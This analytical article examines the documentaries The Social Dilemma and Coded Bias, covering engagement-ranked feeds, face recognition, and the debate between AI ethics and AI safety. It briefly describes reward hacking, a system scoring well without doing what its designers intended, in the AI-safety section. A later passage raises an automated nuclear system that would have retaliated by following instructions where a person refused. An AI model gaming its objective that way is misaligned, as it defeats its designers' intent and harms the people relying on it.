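# The Social Dilemma, Coded Bias and documentaries on algorithmic harm

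## The two films and the terms used to discuss them

*The Social Dilemma* and *Coded Bias* are American documentaries about the harm that automated systems do to the people they sort, score and watch. Both premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 26 January 2020. Jeff Orlowski, who now goes by Orlowski-Yang, directed *The Social Dilemma*, which is about social media feeds. Shalini Kantayya directed *Coded Bias*, which starts with face recognition and moves on to the software that employers, schools and police forces use to judge people. Both films were on Netflix within fifteen months of their premieres.

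Both films are about present harm, meaning damage that deployed AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or groups. The word "present" distinguishes this subject from the concerns of other researchers, who worry mainly about AI systems that nobody has built yet. The two camps have since competed for money and for the attention of the public and legislators.

### The Social Dilemma

Orlowski had made two documentaries on climate change, *Chasing Ice* (2012), about glaciers, and *Chasing Coral* (2017), about reefs, before he began talking to Tristan Harris. Harris is a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns to change how technology companies design their products. In The Social Dilemma's *FAQ*, the filmmakers draw a direct parallel between the fossil fuel industry and the platforms. They filmed in 2018 and 2019, then revised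 the film in March and April 2020, after Sundance, to cover the start of the pandemic. Netflix released the finished 94-minute film on 9 September 2020.

Of the 21 subjects officially listed in The Social Dilemma's *The Film*, eleven used to work at Google, Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, Mozilla or Apple, where they helped build or run the products the film criticizes. They include Harris, Aza Raskin (inventor of the infinite scroll), Tim Kendall (once Facebook's director of monetization), Justin Rosenstein and Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. The outsiders include Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The makers chose insiders because they wanted the causes explained "by the people who contributed to its creation", and they promised to include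 activists and survivors in the campaign around the film.

Orlowski cuts between these interviews and a drama about a fictional family. Ben, a teenager, drifts into an extremist movement through the videos on his phone, and his younger sister Isla becomes depressed after people online criticise her looks. The actor Vincent Kartheiser represents the software by playing three men in a control room who decide what Ben sees next.

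### Coded Bias

Kantayya had also made an environmental film, *Catching the Sun*, about solar power. She found her new subject by reading *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's book on harmful scoring systems, and then watching a talk by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab. Buolamwini became the film's central figure. For a class project, she had tried to build a mirror that would lay other faces over her own. Kendall writes in *Now Streaming* that the software could not find her face until she put on a white mask.

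The film follows Buolamwini from that discovery to her testimony before the US Congress and the founding of her campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League. Kantayya also filmed in London, where police were testing face recognition on the street, in Houston, where an algorithm graded teachers, and in the heavily surveilled Chinese city of Hangzhou, according to ITVS's *Critically Acclaimed Coded Bias to Premiere on PBS* (2021). The interviewees are mostly researchers and campaigners. Nearly all the experts are women, and when someone at Sundance asked Kantayya whether she had intended that, she replied, "I couldn't find any qualified men." The *Coded Bias* cast page lists O'Neil, Safiya Noble (author of *Algorithms of Oppression*), Virginia Eubanks (*Automating Inequality*), Meredith Broussard, Zeynep Tufekci, the human rights lawyer Ravi Naik and Silkie Carlo, director of the British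 civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Deborah Raji and Timnit Gebru, researchers who worked with Buolamwini, also appear.

*Coded Bias* reached its audience more slowly. It played in the US Documentary Competition at Sundance, toured other festivals online, and opened in virtual cinemas (streaming sold through local theatres) in November 2020. The American public broadcaster PBS showed it on 22 March 2021 in its series *Independent Lens*, and Netflix added it on 5 April. The British Council lists its length as 90 minutes, the usual figure, while AFI DOCS lists 83 minutes for the 2020 festival screening.

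O'Neil is in both films, and both official sites list her, but the casts otherwise barely overlap. The films are also loosely linked through the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI. Rashida Richardson, its former director of policy research, speaks in *The Social Dilemma*, and Raji held a fellowship at the institute.

The two films belong to a small group of documentaries that examine a named system, show people it has affected, and call for rules. *The Great Hack* (2019), by Karim Amer and Jehane Noujaim, went from Sundance to Netflix a year earlier. It covers Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and follows David Carroll, an American professor who took legal action in Britain to find out what data the firm held on him. His lawyer, Naik, also appears in *Coded Bias*. Kantayya later made *TikTok, Boom.*, a Sundance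 competition film of 2022, according to PBS's material on *Coded Bias*. *The Social Dilemma* fits this pattern least well because actors play the people it shows being harmed.

### What a recommender system does

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and orders posts or videos accordingly. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* suggests that recommender systems probably shape life online more than any other kind of AI, though they may not be what most people picture when they hear the term "AI".

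In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains how software builds a user's feed. It starts with a pool of candidate posts or videos. On Facebook these have mainly been posts from friends and from pages the user follows, while YouTube draws on a far wider pool. The software uses the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to engage with each candidate, then ranks the candidates from highest estimate to lowest to produce the feed.

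Engagement here means measured responses such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. What a company finally wants is advertising revenue and users who come back, but it has no good way to measure how one post, shown to one person on a Tuesday afternoon, affects either. A click or a comment registers at once. So engagement stands in for the larger goals, and engineers usually combine several kinds of it into a weighted score. In simplified form:

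score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare)

Here P is the predicted probability of each response and the w's are weights that the company picks. In an invented example that ignores reshares, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5. A holiday photo with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.25. A political post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.35, so it ranks higher. This happens because of the weight the company chose for comments, even though nobody programmed the software to favour politics.

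That decision can change what people make as well as what they see. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. The company then switched to expected watch time. When X, formerly Twitter, published its feed code in January 2026, the system still ranked posts by predicted engagement, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, though a large neural network now did work that engineers' hand-written rules had done.

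The Social Dilemma criticizes recommender systems, but Netflix, which distributed the film, uses one too. The filmmakers respond that a subscription service earns the same from a customer who watches ten hours a day as from one who watches an hour a week. Their complaint is therefore about recommender systems used to sell advertising, and readers who take it as an objection to all recommender systems will misjudge both the film and its critics.

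### Face recognition and face classification

In everyday use, "facial recognition" covers several technologies, and *Coded Bias* moves among them. A later guide, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes them by the question each is used to answer.

Face detection determines whether an image contains faces and where they are, without identifying anyone. Face classification assigns an attribute, such as gender, to a face, also without identifying the person. Face recognition, in the strict sense, concerns whose face it is, and it takes two forms. Verification compares one image with one other, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Identification compares one image with a stored collection, called a gallery, as when police look for a suspect in a crowd.

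Facial recognition software turns a face into a digital representation, measures how similar it is to one already on file, and reports a match if the similarity is high enough. It can miss a true match, which is a nuisance for someone locked out of a phone. It can also report a match between images of two different people, called a false positive, which may bring the police to the door of someone whose face resembles a suspect's.

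The white mask story describes a failure of detection. Buolamwini's best-known research, the 2018 Gender Shades study, tested classification, and its subtitle refers to "Commercial Gender Classification". The London police trials used identification. Publicity for the film confused these tasks. PBS's *Coded Bias TCA Bios* (2021) said that in the study Buolamwini showed faces to "facial recognition systems" and had them sort male from female. This mistake is common, and CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, argues that many claims about the dangers of face recognition are really about classification.

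The distinction between recognition and analysis affects what a test result shows. A high error rate in guessing gender is evidence about software that guesses gender. It gives a reason to suspect that recognition software, perhaps trained on similarly lopsided collections of photographs, has a similar weakness, but only a test of recognition can show whether it does, and how badly. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has split its testing programme into one track for recognition and another for analysis "to bring clarity". Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, explains the difference through questions such as "same person or not?" for recognition and "how old?" for analysis.

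### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the research and campaigning tradition centred on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. AI safety is the tradition centred on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and preventing catastrophe. The two have different origins, which *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces.

AI ethics developed from older work on technology and society, and gained strength when systems already in use began to cause visible, documented harm. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) traces the field's beginnings to studies of discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018.

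The field of AI safety began with an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine much more intelligent than people could be an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into an engineering agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, strongly influenced the field. Much of the field's attention now goes to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Face-matching programs and feed-ranking systems are not frontier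 AI because each is built for one job.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics and AI safety research share concerns about opaque systems and weak governance, but ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers focus on anticipated risks. Researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, which accounted for 83.1 per cent of collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's network of conference authors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4 per cent of their papers in a category they call disengagement, but this includes technical papers that have no reason to mention the other field, so the division is smaller than the figure suggests. They classed only 32 papers as openly hostile.

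AI safety was still a tiny research field in 2020. Silva used a language model to classify papers accepted at ten leading conferences, and estimated that 0.5 per cent were about safety that year, compared with 6.4 per cent in 2025. With so little safety research to draw on, a film about AI and harm released in January 2020 was likely to resemble work in AI ethics.

The label fits *Coded Bias* easily. Buolamwini, Gebru and Noble wrote some of the studies that the field grew from. The film's remedy is regulation. "We need laws", Buolamwini says in a line that the Human Rights Watch Film Festival used to present the film. Kantayya told the Women's Media Center that she had put women and people of color at the front because they were leading "the fight for ethics in A.I." She told the Sundance audience that most ideas about AI came from imagining the future, and that she wanted to show what AI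 was "in the now".

*The Social Dilemma* is harder to classify. It is usually grouped with *Coded Bias* because it deals with deployed systems and named companies and features O'Neil and Rashida Richardson. Yet its main speakers came from product design and engineering and had no particular tie to the ethics conferences. A safety researcher could describe its subject, a feed that promotes engagement at its users' expense, as a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal. The film's warning was also sweeping from the start, with the Sundance Institute's festival programme note, *The Social Dilemma*, describing hidden AI as "putting civilization on a programmed path toward self-destruction".

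## Coded Bias and the case that AI already harms people

Kantayya never states the argument of *Coded Bias* in one place. She builds it from scenes in Massachusetts, London, Houston, Philadelphia, Brooklyn and Hangzhou. In the transcript that PBS published with its broadcast version, it comes out roughly like this:

1. Software that learns from data learns from the records of an unequal society.
2. Companies and public bodies use it on people who can neither inspect nor contest the results.
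3. Its errors fall hardest on those with the least power.
4. Therefore it needs law as well as better code.

If bad data were the only problem, engineers could fix it with better data, as they did in one case in the film. To show that a law is needed, Kantayya also has to show that people in power can abuse a system that works perfectly, a point Buolamwini makes about halfway through.

### What the software learns from

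Buolamwini built her mirror for a class called Science Fabrication, in which students read science fiction and made something inspired by it. When the software tracked the white mask better than her own face, she first wondered about the lighting and the camera angle. Then she looked at the photo collections that developers use to train software to detect faces, and found that many contained mostly men and mostly lighter-skinned people. Kantayya does not establish which photos that program was trained on, so attributing the problem to its training data is an inference, though a reasonable one.

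Amazon's hiring software illustrates the same premise in a different way. The company's engineers built a résumé-sorting tool that learned from Amazon's own history, in which few women held powerful technical jobs. An interviewee says it rejected every résumé from a woman. The news report that Kantayya plays just beforehand says only that the program was biased against women and that Amazon abandoned it.

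These two failures need different fixes. The photograph collections misrepresented the world, and a developer can correct that by adding the missing faces. Amazon's records were accurate, and training on more of them would only have strengthened the same preference, so somebody has to decide that the past is a bad guide. O'Neil has this kind of case in mind when she says the mathematics "isn't racist or sexist, but the data embeds the past".

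### People who cannot see the score or answer it

Daniel Santos, a middle school teacher in Houston, had twice won Teacher of the Year, and administrators had rated him excellent for years. Then a "value-added model" classed him as a bad teacher. Such a model predicts each pupil's test score from earlier results and attributes the difference to the teacher. If the model predicts a class average of 70 and the class averages 67, the teacher scores minus 3, even if the cause was a flu outbreak or a poor prediction. O'Neil, who had looked at a similar model in New York, thought it only a little better than random. Santos could not check his score because the company that made the Houston model kept parts of it secret.

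His union sued the school district under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars American states from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In 2017 the court ruled that the due process claim was strong enough to go to trial and dismissed the teachers' other claims. The district then settled. An interviewee says a judge found that the district had violated the teachers' rights, but the ruling didn't go that far. The case still gives Kantayya her best legal idea, that a person who loses something important because of a score deserves an explanation they can dispute. Nobody has to prove racial bias, or even that the score is usually wrong, to make this argument.

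In Philadelphia, software rated a person on probation as high risk four years after they had come home from prison, even though they had a job and had received commendations from the mayor and the city council. They asked their probation officer whether the system could take any of this into account, and the officer said no. The rating meant they had to report in person every week, which could have made them lose their job and so increased the risk the software was supposed to predict.

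O'Neil describes the common problem as one of power. A bank can use software to score an applicant, who has no way to do the same to the bank. People also cannot easily avoid AI. Buolamwini (2019) told the House science committee in written testimony that someone who tries may still have a neighbour with a face-recognising camera, or apply to an employer that screens résumés automatically without saying so.

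### Who bears the errors

Kantayya filmed police using face recognition in London because American police would not have let her see it, and she has said that no US law would have made the process visible to her. Silkie Carlo and her colleagues at Big Brother Watch stand near a police van that compares passing faces with a watchlist. Four plainclothes officers stop a Black 14-year-old in school uniform, search him, take his fingerprints and, after ten or fifteen minutes, conclude that they have the wrong person. In PBS's *"Coded Bias" Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kantayya says this is the moment that moves her every time she sees it.

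Carlo says that 98 per cent of the matches police received pointed to an innocent person, a figure her group got through freedom of information requests. Because it is a share of alerts, it reveals little about how often the software misjudges a face. Few people in a shopping crowd are on a watchlist, so even a fairly accurate system will produce mostly false alerts. The figure also doesn't show whether errors differ by race.

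The film's better evidence for its third premise is where institutions choose to use the software. At Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, a landlord wanted to replace key fobs with face recognition. When tenants broke a rule, managers were already sending them photographs of themselves, circled and annotated. One tenant asks why the landlord chose their building, where most residents were Black and brown, rather than his building in Lower Manhattan, where people paid about $5,000 a month. If police and landlords watch some neighbourhoods more than others, people in those neighbourhoods will suffer more of the software's mistakes, even if it is equally accurate for everybody.

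Unequal accuracy would add to that burden, and Kantayya relies on Buolamwini's audits for evidence of it. Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate, was lead author of one audit, which tested Amazon's face analysis software. An Amazon vice-president replied that facial analysis and facial recognition were completely different technologies. Buolamwini says on camera that this "doesn't even make sense". She is right that the two can share methods and weaknesses. But the executive was partly right, and the film never explains that testing how well software guesses gender doesn't test how well it matches faces.

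### Why better code is not enough

After Buolamwini sent IBM her results, its staff reproduced them, changed the system and improved its performance on darker-skinned women. This improvement is welcome but could undermine the film's conclusion, and Buolamwini addresses that directly: "Even if I'm perfectly classified, that just enables surveillance." Police in London, for example, fined a man without any error by the software. He disagreed with the cameras and pulled his jacket up over his face as he walked past, and police stopped him and demanded identification before fining him.

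Kantayya uses China as her example of surveillance that mostly works. A resident of Hangzhou goes about her day under cameras, and an interviewee says Chinese citizens must submit to face recognition to get internet service. Another interviewee describes a social credit score that falls when a person criticises the Communist Party, which also lowers the scores of friends and family. China had a patchwork of local trials, blacklists for people who defied court orders, and records on companies, but no such national score. The mistake matters because the film then claims that Americans are scored too, and that the key difference is China's openness about it. That comparison leaves out courts, elections and a free press, which the film's own campaigners use.

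Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, worries more about quiet manipulation than about a police state. She describes a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed 61 million users an election-day message, sometimes with pictures of friends who had voted, and brought about 300,000 more people to the polls. She says that about 100,000 votes decided the 2016 presidential election, and that one such message could easily turn out three times that number. The comparison fails because the experiment added about one voter for every 200 users, spread over the whole country and both parties, while the votes that decided 2016 were in three states where about 14 million people voted in total. At that rate, adding 100,000 votes to one side would require showing the message to 20 million users in those states, all of them on that side. She is still right that outsiders would struggle to notice if Facebook tried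 to sway an election, because each user sees only their own screen.

Kantayya cuts between biased data and state surveillance with little warning, so a viewer could take them for a single problem. But her conclusion depends on both, because the remedy for bias alone would be better engineering, and a film only about surveillance would leave out Santos, who wasn't being watched.

The people in the film therefore seek legal remedies. O'Neil wants "an FDA for algorithms", after the US agency that approves medicines. Anyone who wanted to use software that could deprive people of their liberty, livelihood or money would first have to show that it worked, was legal and did not discriminate. At present the person harmed has to prove the harm afterwards, often without access to the code. Big Brother Watch and Jenny Jones, a member of the House of Lords whom police had listed as a domestic extremist,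 take the London police to court. In Brooklyn the landlord withdraws his plan, but the tenants start asking for a state ban because he could bring it back.

The film builds to Buolamwini's testimony before a House committee in May 2019. Questioned by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, she says that the software works best on white men and that white men mostly design it. Jim Jordan, a conservative Republican, is alarmed that the FBI could search driver's licence photographs from 18 states without any elected official having decided to allow it, and he calls for a "time-out". In The Next Web's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021), Kantayya said that until this hearing she did not know she had a film. It gave her an ending in which the woman whose face the software could not detect addresses Congress. More usefully for her argument, it showed two politicians reaching the same demand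 for different reasons. Ocasio-Cortez objected to who built the software and whom it failed, while Jordan's objection would apply even if it worked for everyone.

### Science fiction and the synthetic narrator

Kantayya loves science fiction, especially *Brazil*, *Gattaca* and *Blade Runner*. Filmmaker Magazine's *Male Science Fiction Movies are About Men Having a Romance* takes its title from her complaint about the men who make most of it. Early in *Coded Bias*, she contrasts the genre with real AI. Over clips of HAL 9000, the Terminator, Commander Data and C-3PO, data journalist Meredith Broussard says that most ideas about AI come from Hollywood. Broussard says robots that think like people and take over the world are "all totally imaginary", and that what exists today is narrow AI, which "is just math".

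Narrow AI is software that does one job, such as finding faces, while general AI could learn most of the tasks that people can. Broussard does not use the term "general AI" in the broadcast version, where the film robots represent it. In 2020 her contrast fairly described the systems that judged Santos or scanned faces in London. It now works poorly as a line between real and imaginary AI, because millions of people use general-purpose models every day. Being "just math" would not make a future system harmless either, since the whole film is about mathematics that takes away people's jobs and liberty. Broussard's remark leaves open whether such a system could escape human control.

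The film's narrator is a synthetic voice that opens by greeting the world and calling humans "super cool", words that come from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist abuse from Twitter users and lasted 16 hours. The voice later speaks as a hiring filter, an insurance model and a black box, and says its mistakes are "not my fault" because it was "optimized for efficiency". The satire works well because officials do use software to avoid blame this way. But it also portrays AI as having a will of its own, while the interviewees insist that the will belongs to people. Tufekci puts their position most clearly when she says the question is what "the powerful" will do to us with AI, not what AI will do on its own.

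Near the end of the film, an interviewee tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw signals of an American nuclear attack and judged them false. She says an automatic system would have retaliated because it was programmed to. The film has dismissed robot rebellion as fantasy, but the software in this story might have killed a large part of humanity by following its instructions when a person should have disobeyed them. AI safety researchers also worry about this danger, although Kantayya does not connect the story to them.

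### Buolamwini on existential risk

Three years after the premiere, newspapers and governments were discussing existential risk. Buolamwini responded in her memoir, *Unmasking AI* (2023), which the publisher says goes "beyond the headlines about existential risks produced by Big Tech". MIT Technology Review published the relevant passage that October as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. In it, Buolamwini first observes that software can kill without being superintelligent. A car can kill a pedestrian it fails to detect, and a false match can get someone killed by sending armed police after the wrong person. She also describes slower harms, borrowing the idea of "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for institutions that keep people from meeting basic needs. She calls the victims "excoded". A hospital's software may deny them a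 transplant, or a landlord's software may deny them a flat.

From this she draws her best-known conclusion, that existing systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". This is too strong as a general rule. Engineers build flood defences against floods that have not happened, and decide how high to build them based on how likely a flood is and how much it would destroy. A safety researcher would also reject the word "sentient", since a system could do great damage without feeling anything.

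Her case is stronger where it is narrower. She objects to people who play down existing harm by calling hypothetical harm more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her essay includes no figures to support this empirical claim. She also proposes a test of sincerity, since a company that believes its tools could end humanity can decline to release them. Executives usually reply that a less careful rival would release something similar, but in doing so they concede that their fear has not been enough to stop them from releasing the tools.

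She still supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and says she is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems". But she rejects the inference that dangerous software will lead to a superintelligent agent that destroys everyone, and she objects to putting that scenario ahead of helping people who have already been injured.

In October 2023 Buolamwini made the same case on the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris of *The Social Dilemma* co-founded. *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023) presents the episode as a challenge to technology leaders who call for AI "alignment", meaning AI that does what people intend. She named bias, discrimination and the concentration of power in technology companies as the most urgent risks. The Center also released the episode under a title that called AI bias "existential", applying the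 word to harms far short of human extinction.

She has since put even less emphasis on accuracy. In a live interview from the film's five-year anniversary tour, carried by PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026), she said that more inclusive data had never been a sufficient answer because "accurate systems can be abused". She now tells American air travellers that they have the right to refuse a face scan. She says most don't know this because staff just tell them to step up to the camera.

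### Gebru, Raji and Kantayya after the film

Timnit Gebru has gone further than Buolamwini in attacking the companies that build frontier AI. When *Coded Bias* premiered, she was co-leading Google's ethical AI team. She lost that job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes the paper as a warning about the models' financial cost, harm to the environment and tendency to promote racism. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where academics, activists and engineers work without being employed by a technology company.

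She thinks the rest of the field needs the same independence. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in the interview *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research is "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that researchers test models on their training data, which makes the results look better than they are. She wants funding that doesn't come from corporations or the military. She sees Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds tools to revive a language, as an example to follow.

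In September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, according to Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). She used the attention to dispute claims of existential risk from AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing laws. She calls the result "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules that should restrain them.

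The claim about liability is the stronger of the two. Courts can apply existing law to a company whatever its executives believe about superintelligence, just as the Houston teachers used a constitutional amendment from 1868 to challenge a secret formula. Gebru's description of the products as "faulty, unreliable systems" is harder to defend as a general account in 2026, when the best models do a good deal of skilled work well. They still make mistakes, but the argument for liability doesn't depend on their being unreliable, because a capable system can injure people too.

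Raji has built her career on audits like the one she and Buolamwini ran on Amazon, in which outsiders test a company's product and publish the results. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, argues that policy debates about AI ethics too often assume that deployed systems work, when many fail at the task they are sold to do. An audit tests that assumption by checking whether a product does what its seller promised, before anyone debates whether it should do that at all. The paper's argument complements Buolamwini's warning about accurate systems.

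Kantayya, meanwhile, turned from facial recognition to social media, the subject of *The Social Dilemma*. She was already preparing a film about TikTok when *Coded Bias* reached Netflix. *TikTok, Boom.* (2022) follows young people who made their names on the app. Its main subjects are users, whereas Orlowski had relied on former executives.

### Ghost in the Machine

Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which played at Sundance in 2026, extends this criticism to the idea of intelligence itself. *Coded Bias* includes an early version of this argument. Broussard says that when AI started at Dartmouth College in 1956, perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on it, and one faction decided that a machine could demonstrate intelligence by playing chess. She says that ideas that now seem normal came from "a very small and homogeneous group of people".

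Veatch connects the idea to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. The two are historically linked through Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and also pioneered correlation and regression, statistical methods that underlie much of machine learning. Lewis Terman, the psychologist who popularised IQ testing in the United States, hoped the tests would help stop people with low scores from having children. Both men treated mental ability as a quantity for ranking people.

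If that ranking survives in the goals of the AI industry, Kantayya's remedies are too mild. Buolamwini says in *Coded Bias* that she is excited about what technology could do, and she campaigns on the assumption that rules and better practice can produce systems worth having. Veatch's thesis casts doubt on that goal. But a method's origin does not determine how it is used now. Researchers who measure racial discrimination use regression too, and Buolamwini's own audits depend on statistics. To support Veatch's thesis, a critic has to show that eugenic assumptions still guide what companies build.

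Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attempted this in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence through a series of movements that they say inherited eugenic ideals. Much of their evidence concerns what influential people believed and whom they funded. That evidence can help explain why the industry wants to build such machines, but it would not have helped Santos contest his score.

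## The Social Dilemma and the case against feeds built to hold attention

Orlowski has to show that a product can harm people who keep choosing it, which is harder than what Kantayya had to show. Daniel Santos never asked for an algorithm to grade his teaching, and the schoolboy whom London police stopped had not agreed to a face scan. People open Instagram by choice, often many times a day, and many of them enjoy it.

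The film's argument is that advertisers pay platforms for attention, so the platforms build software that learns to predict what will hold a person's attention, and to prolong it. It argues that what holds attention is often not what that person, or their society, would choose on reflection, and that across billions of users this produces compulsive use, distress, false belief and division. Early in the film, Harris rehearses a talk about the industry's scandals, from stolen data to hacked elections, and asks whether something beneath them is "causing all these things to happen at once" (transcript, Scraps from the Loft, 2020). The rest of the film depends on there being such a common cause.

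### Advertising pays for attention

Tim Kendall joined Facebook when it was about two years old to work out how it would make money. He and his colleagues envied Google's advertising business and chose the same model. Users pay nothing, so, in the old saying Harris repeats, "you are the product". Lanier finds this too simple and thinks the product is the "gradual, slight, imperceptible change in your own behavior and perception". Zuboff says the companies sell advertisers certainty about what people will do.

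Harris's version is much easier to defend than Lanier's or Zuboff's because it doesn't require online advertising to work far better than the older kind. Newspapers and television stations sold their audiences' attention long before Facebook did, and Rosenstein admits on camera that cable television has the same business model. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview three months after the Netflix release with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, Harris concedes that advertising is "not that persuasive overall". He objects to a business that depends on technology getting better every year at influencing what people do, including whether they put the phone down. This objection applies even when the advertising fails, because people who buy nothing can still lose hours to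 scrolling.

### How the software learns to hold it

Platforms record what users click on and how long they pause over each picture. Raskin says the companies keep this data rather than sell it, because they use it to build models that predict behaviour, and "whoever has the best model wins". According to Harris, the algorithms serve three goals: engagement, which keeps people scrolling; growth, which brings them back with their friends; and advertising revenue. Kendall remembers people at Facebook talking about giving Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, "dials" for each goal, so that he could ask for more users in Korea or slightly more ads.

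Some of the techniques in the film have little to do with ranking. Harris compares pulling down a feed to refresh it with playing a slot machine, since the user never knows whether a reward is coming. Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, asks why an email announcing that a friend has tagged you in a photo doesn't contain the photo. If it did, you would not need to visit the site. Designers chose these features and tested variants on users. A law that dealt only with recommender systems would not affect these features.

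Prediction matters most in the ranking, and an invented example shows how a less popular post can rank higher. Post A is a friend's picture of a new puppy, and Post B accuses a local school of a cover-up. A like is worth 1 point, a comment 15 and a share 30. The table gives the predicted chance that one user will like, comment on or share each post.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
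| Points | 1 | 15 | 30 | |
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 2.93 |

The weighted scores are:

A = (0.20 × 1) + (0.02 × 15) + (0.01 × 30) = 0.80

B = (0.08 × 1) + (0.09 × 15) + (0.05 × 30) = 2.93

The feed shows B first. Yet if these chances held for 1,000 people, 200 would like A and only 80 would like B. If every response counted for one point, A would come first, with a score of 0.23 to B's 0.22. An insult in the comments adds as much to B's score as a thank-you, and the score would be the same if the accusation were false.

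Facebook's real points system was similar. In January 2018 its head of News Feed announced that the feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*). Internal documents later showed that Facebook measured success by giving a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a fuller reshare 30 (Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). It then adjusted the points according to how well the people involved knew each other.

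The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed soon complained that the new system rewarded divisive posts. He pointed to one of BuzzFeed's own, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Both accounts describe publishers doing what the new system encouraged, though neither measures the effect on readers, and BuzzFeed had reason to complain because it had lost traffic.

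The same documents complicate the film's picture of companies that want as much of users' time as possible. Time spent on Facebook fell after the change, as Zuckerberg had said it would. Comments had been declining for a year, and the company feared that people would eventually leave. It accepted less of their time in exchange for more conversation and more daily visitors.

### Why people keep choosing it

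Wiblin, who trained as an economist, asked Harris why people use Facebook if it is bad for them. Harris answered with the example of drivers who turn to stare at a car crash as they pass it on a motorway. A company that treats attention as preference would conclude that they want more crashes.

The interviewees offer their own habits as evidence. When Kendall was president of Pinterest, he would come home to two small children and stand in the pantry, typing emails or looking at Pinterest. Raskin had to write software to stop himself reading Reddit. Anna Lembke, an addiction specialist at Stanford, calls social media "a drug" that works through the need to connect with other people. These accounts are persuasive evidence that knowing the tricks doesn't protect you from them, but they can't establish how many users have the problem. Wiblin gives a more general reason to expect it: companies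 that earn in proportion to users' time will make their products hard to put down, whether or not that time benefits the users.

Orlowski interviews Haidt about teenagers. Haidt compares recent American figures with those from around 2010 or earlier. Hospital admissions for self-harm had risen 62 per cent among older teenage girls and 189 per cent among preteens, while suicides had risen 70 per cent in the older group and 151 per cent in the younger. Haidt blames social media because the increase began as a generation started using it in middle school, but this argument relies on timing, and researchers dispute the cause.

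False belief needs a different explanation, because someone who enjoys a conspiracy theory may never feel harmed by it. Wiblin offers one that the film doesn't. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a mistaken political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it, but it harms everyone when millions share it. Pollution works the same way, so this is a better argument for regulation than the one about willpower.

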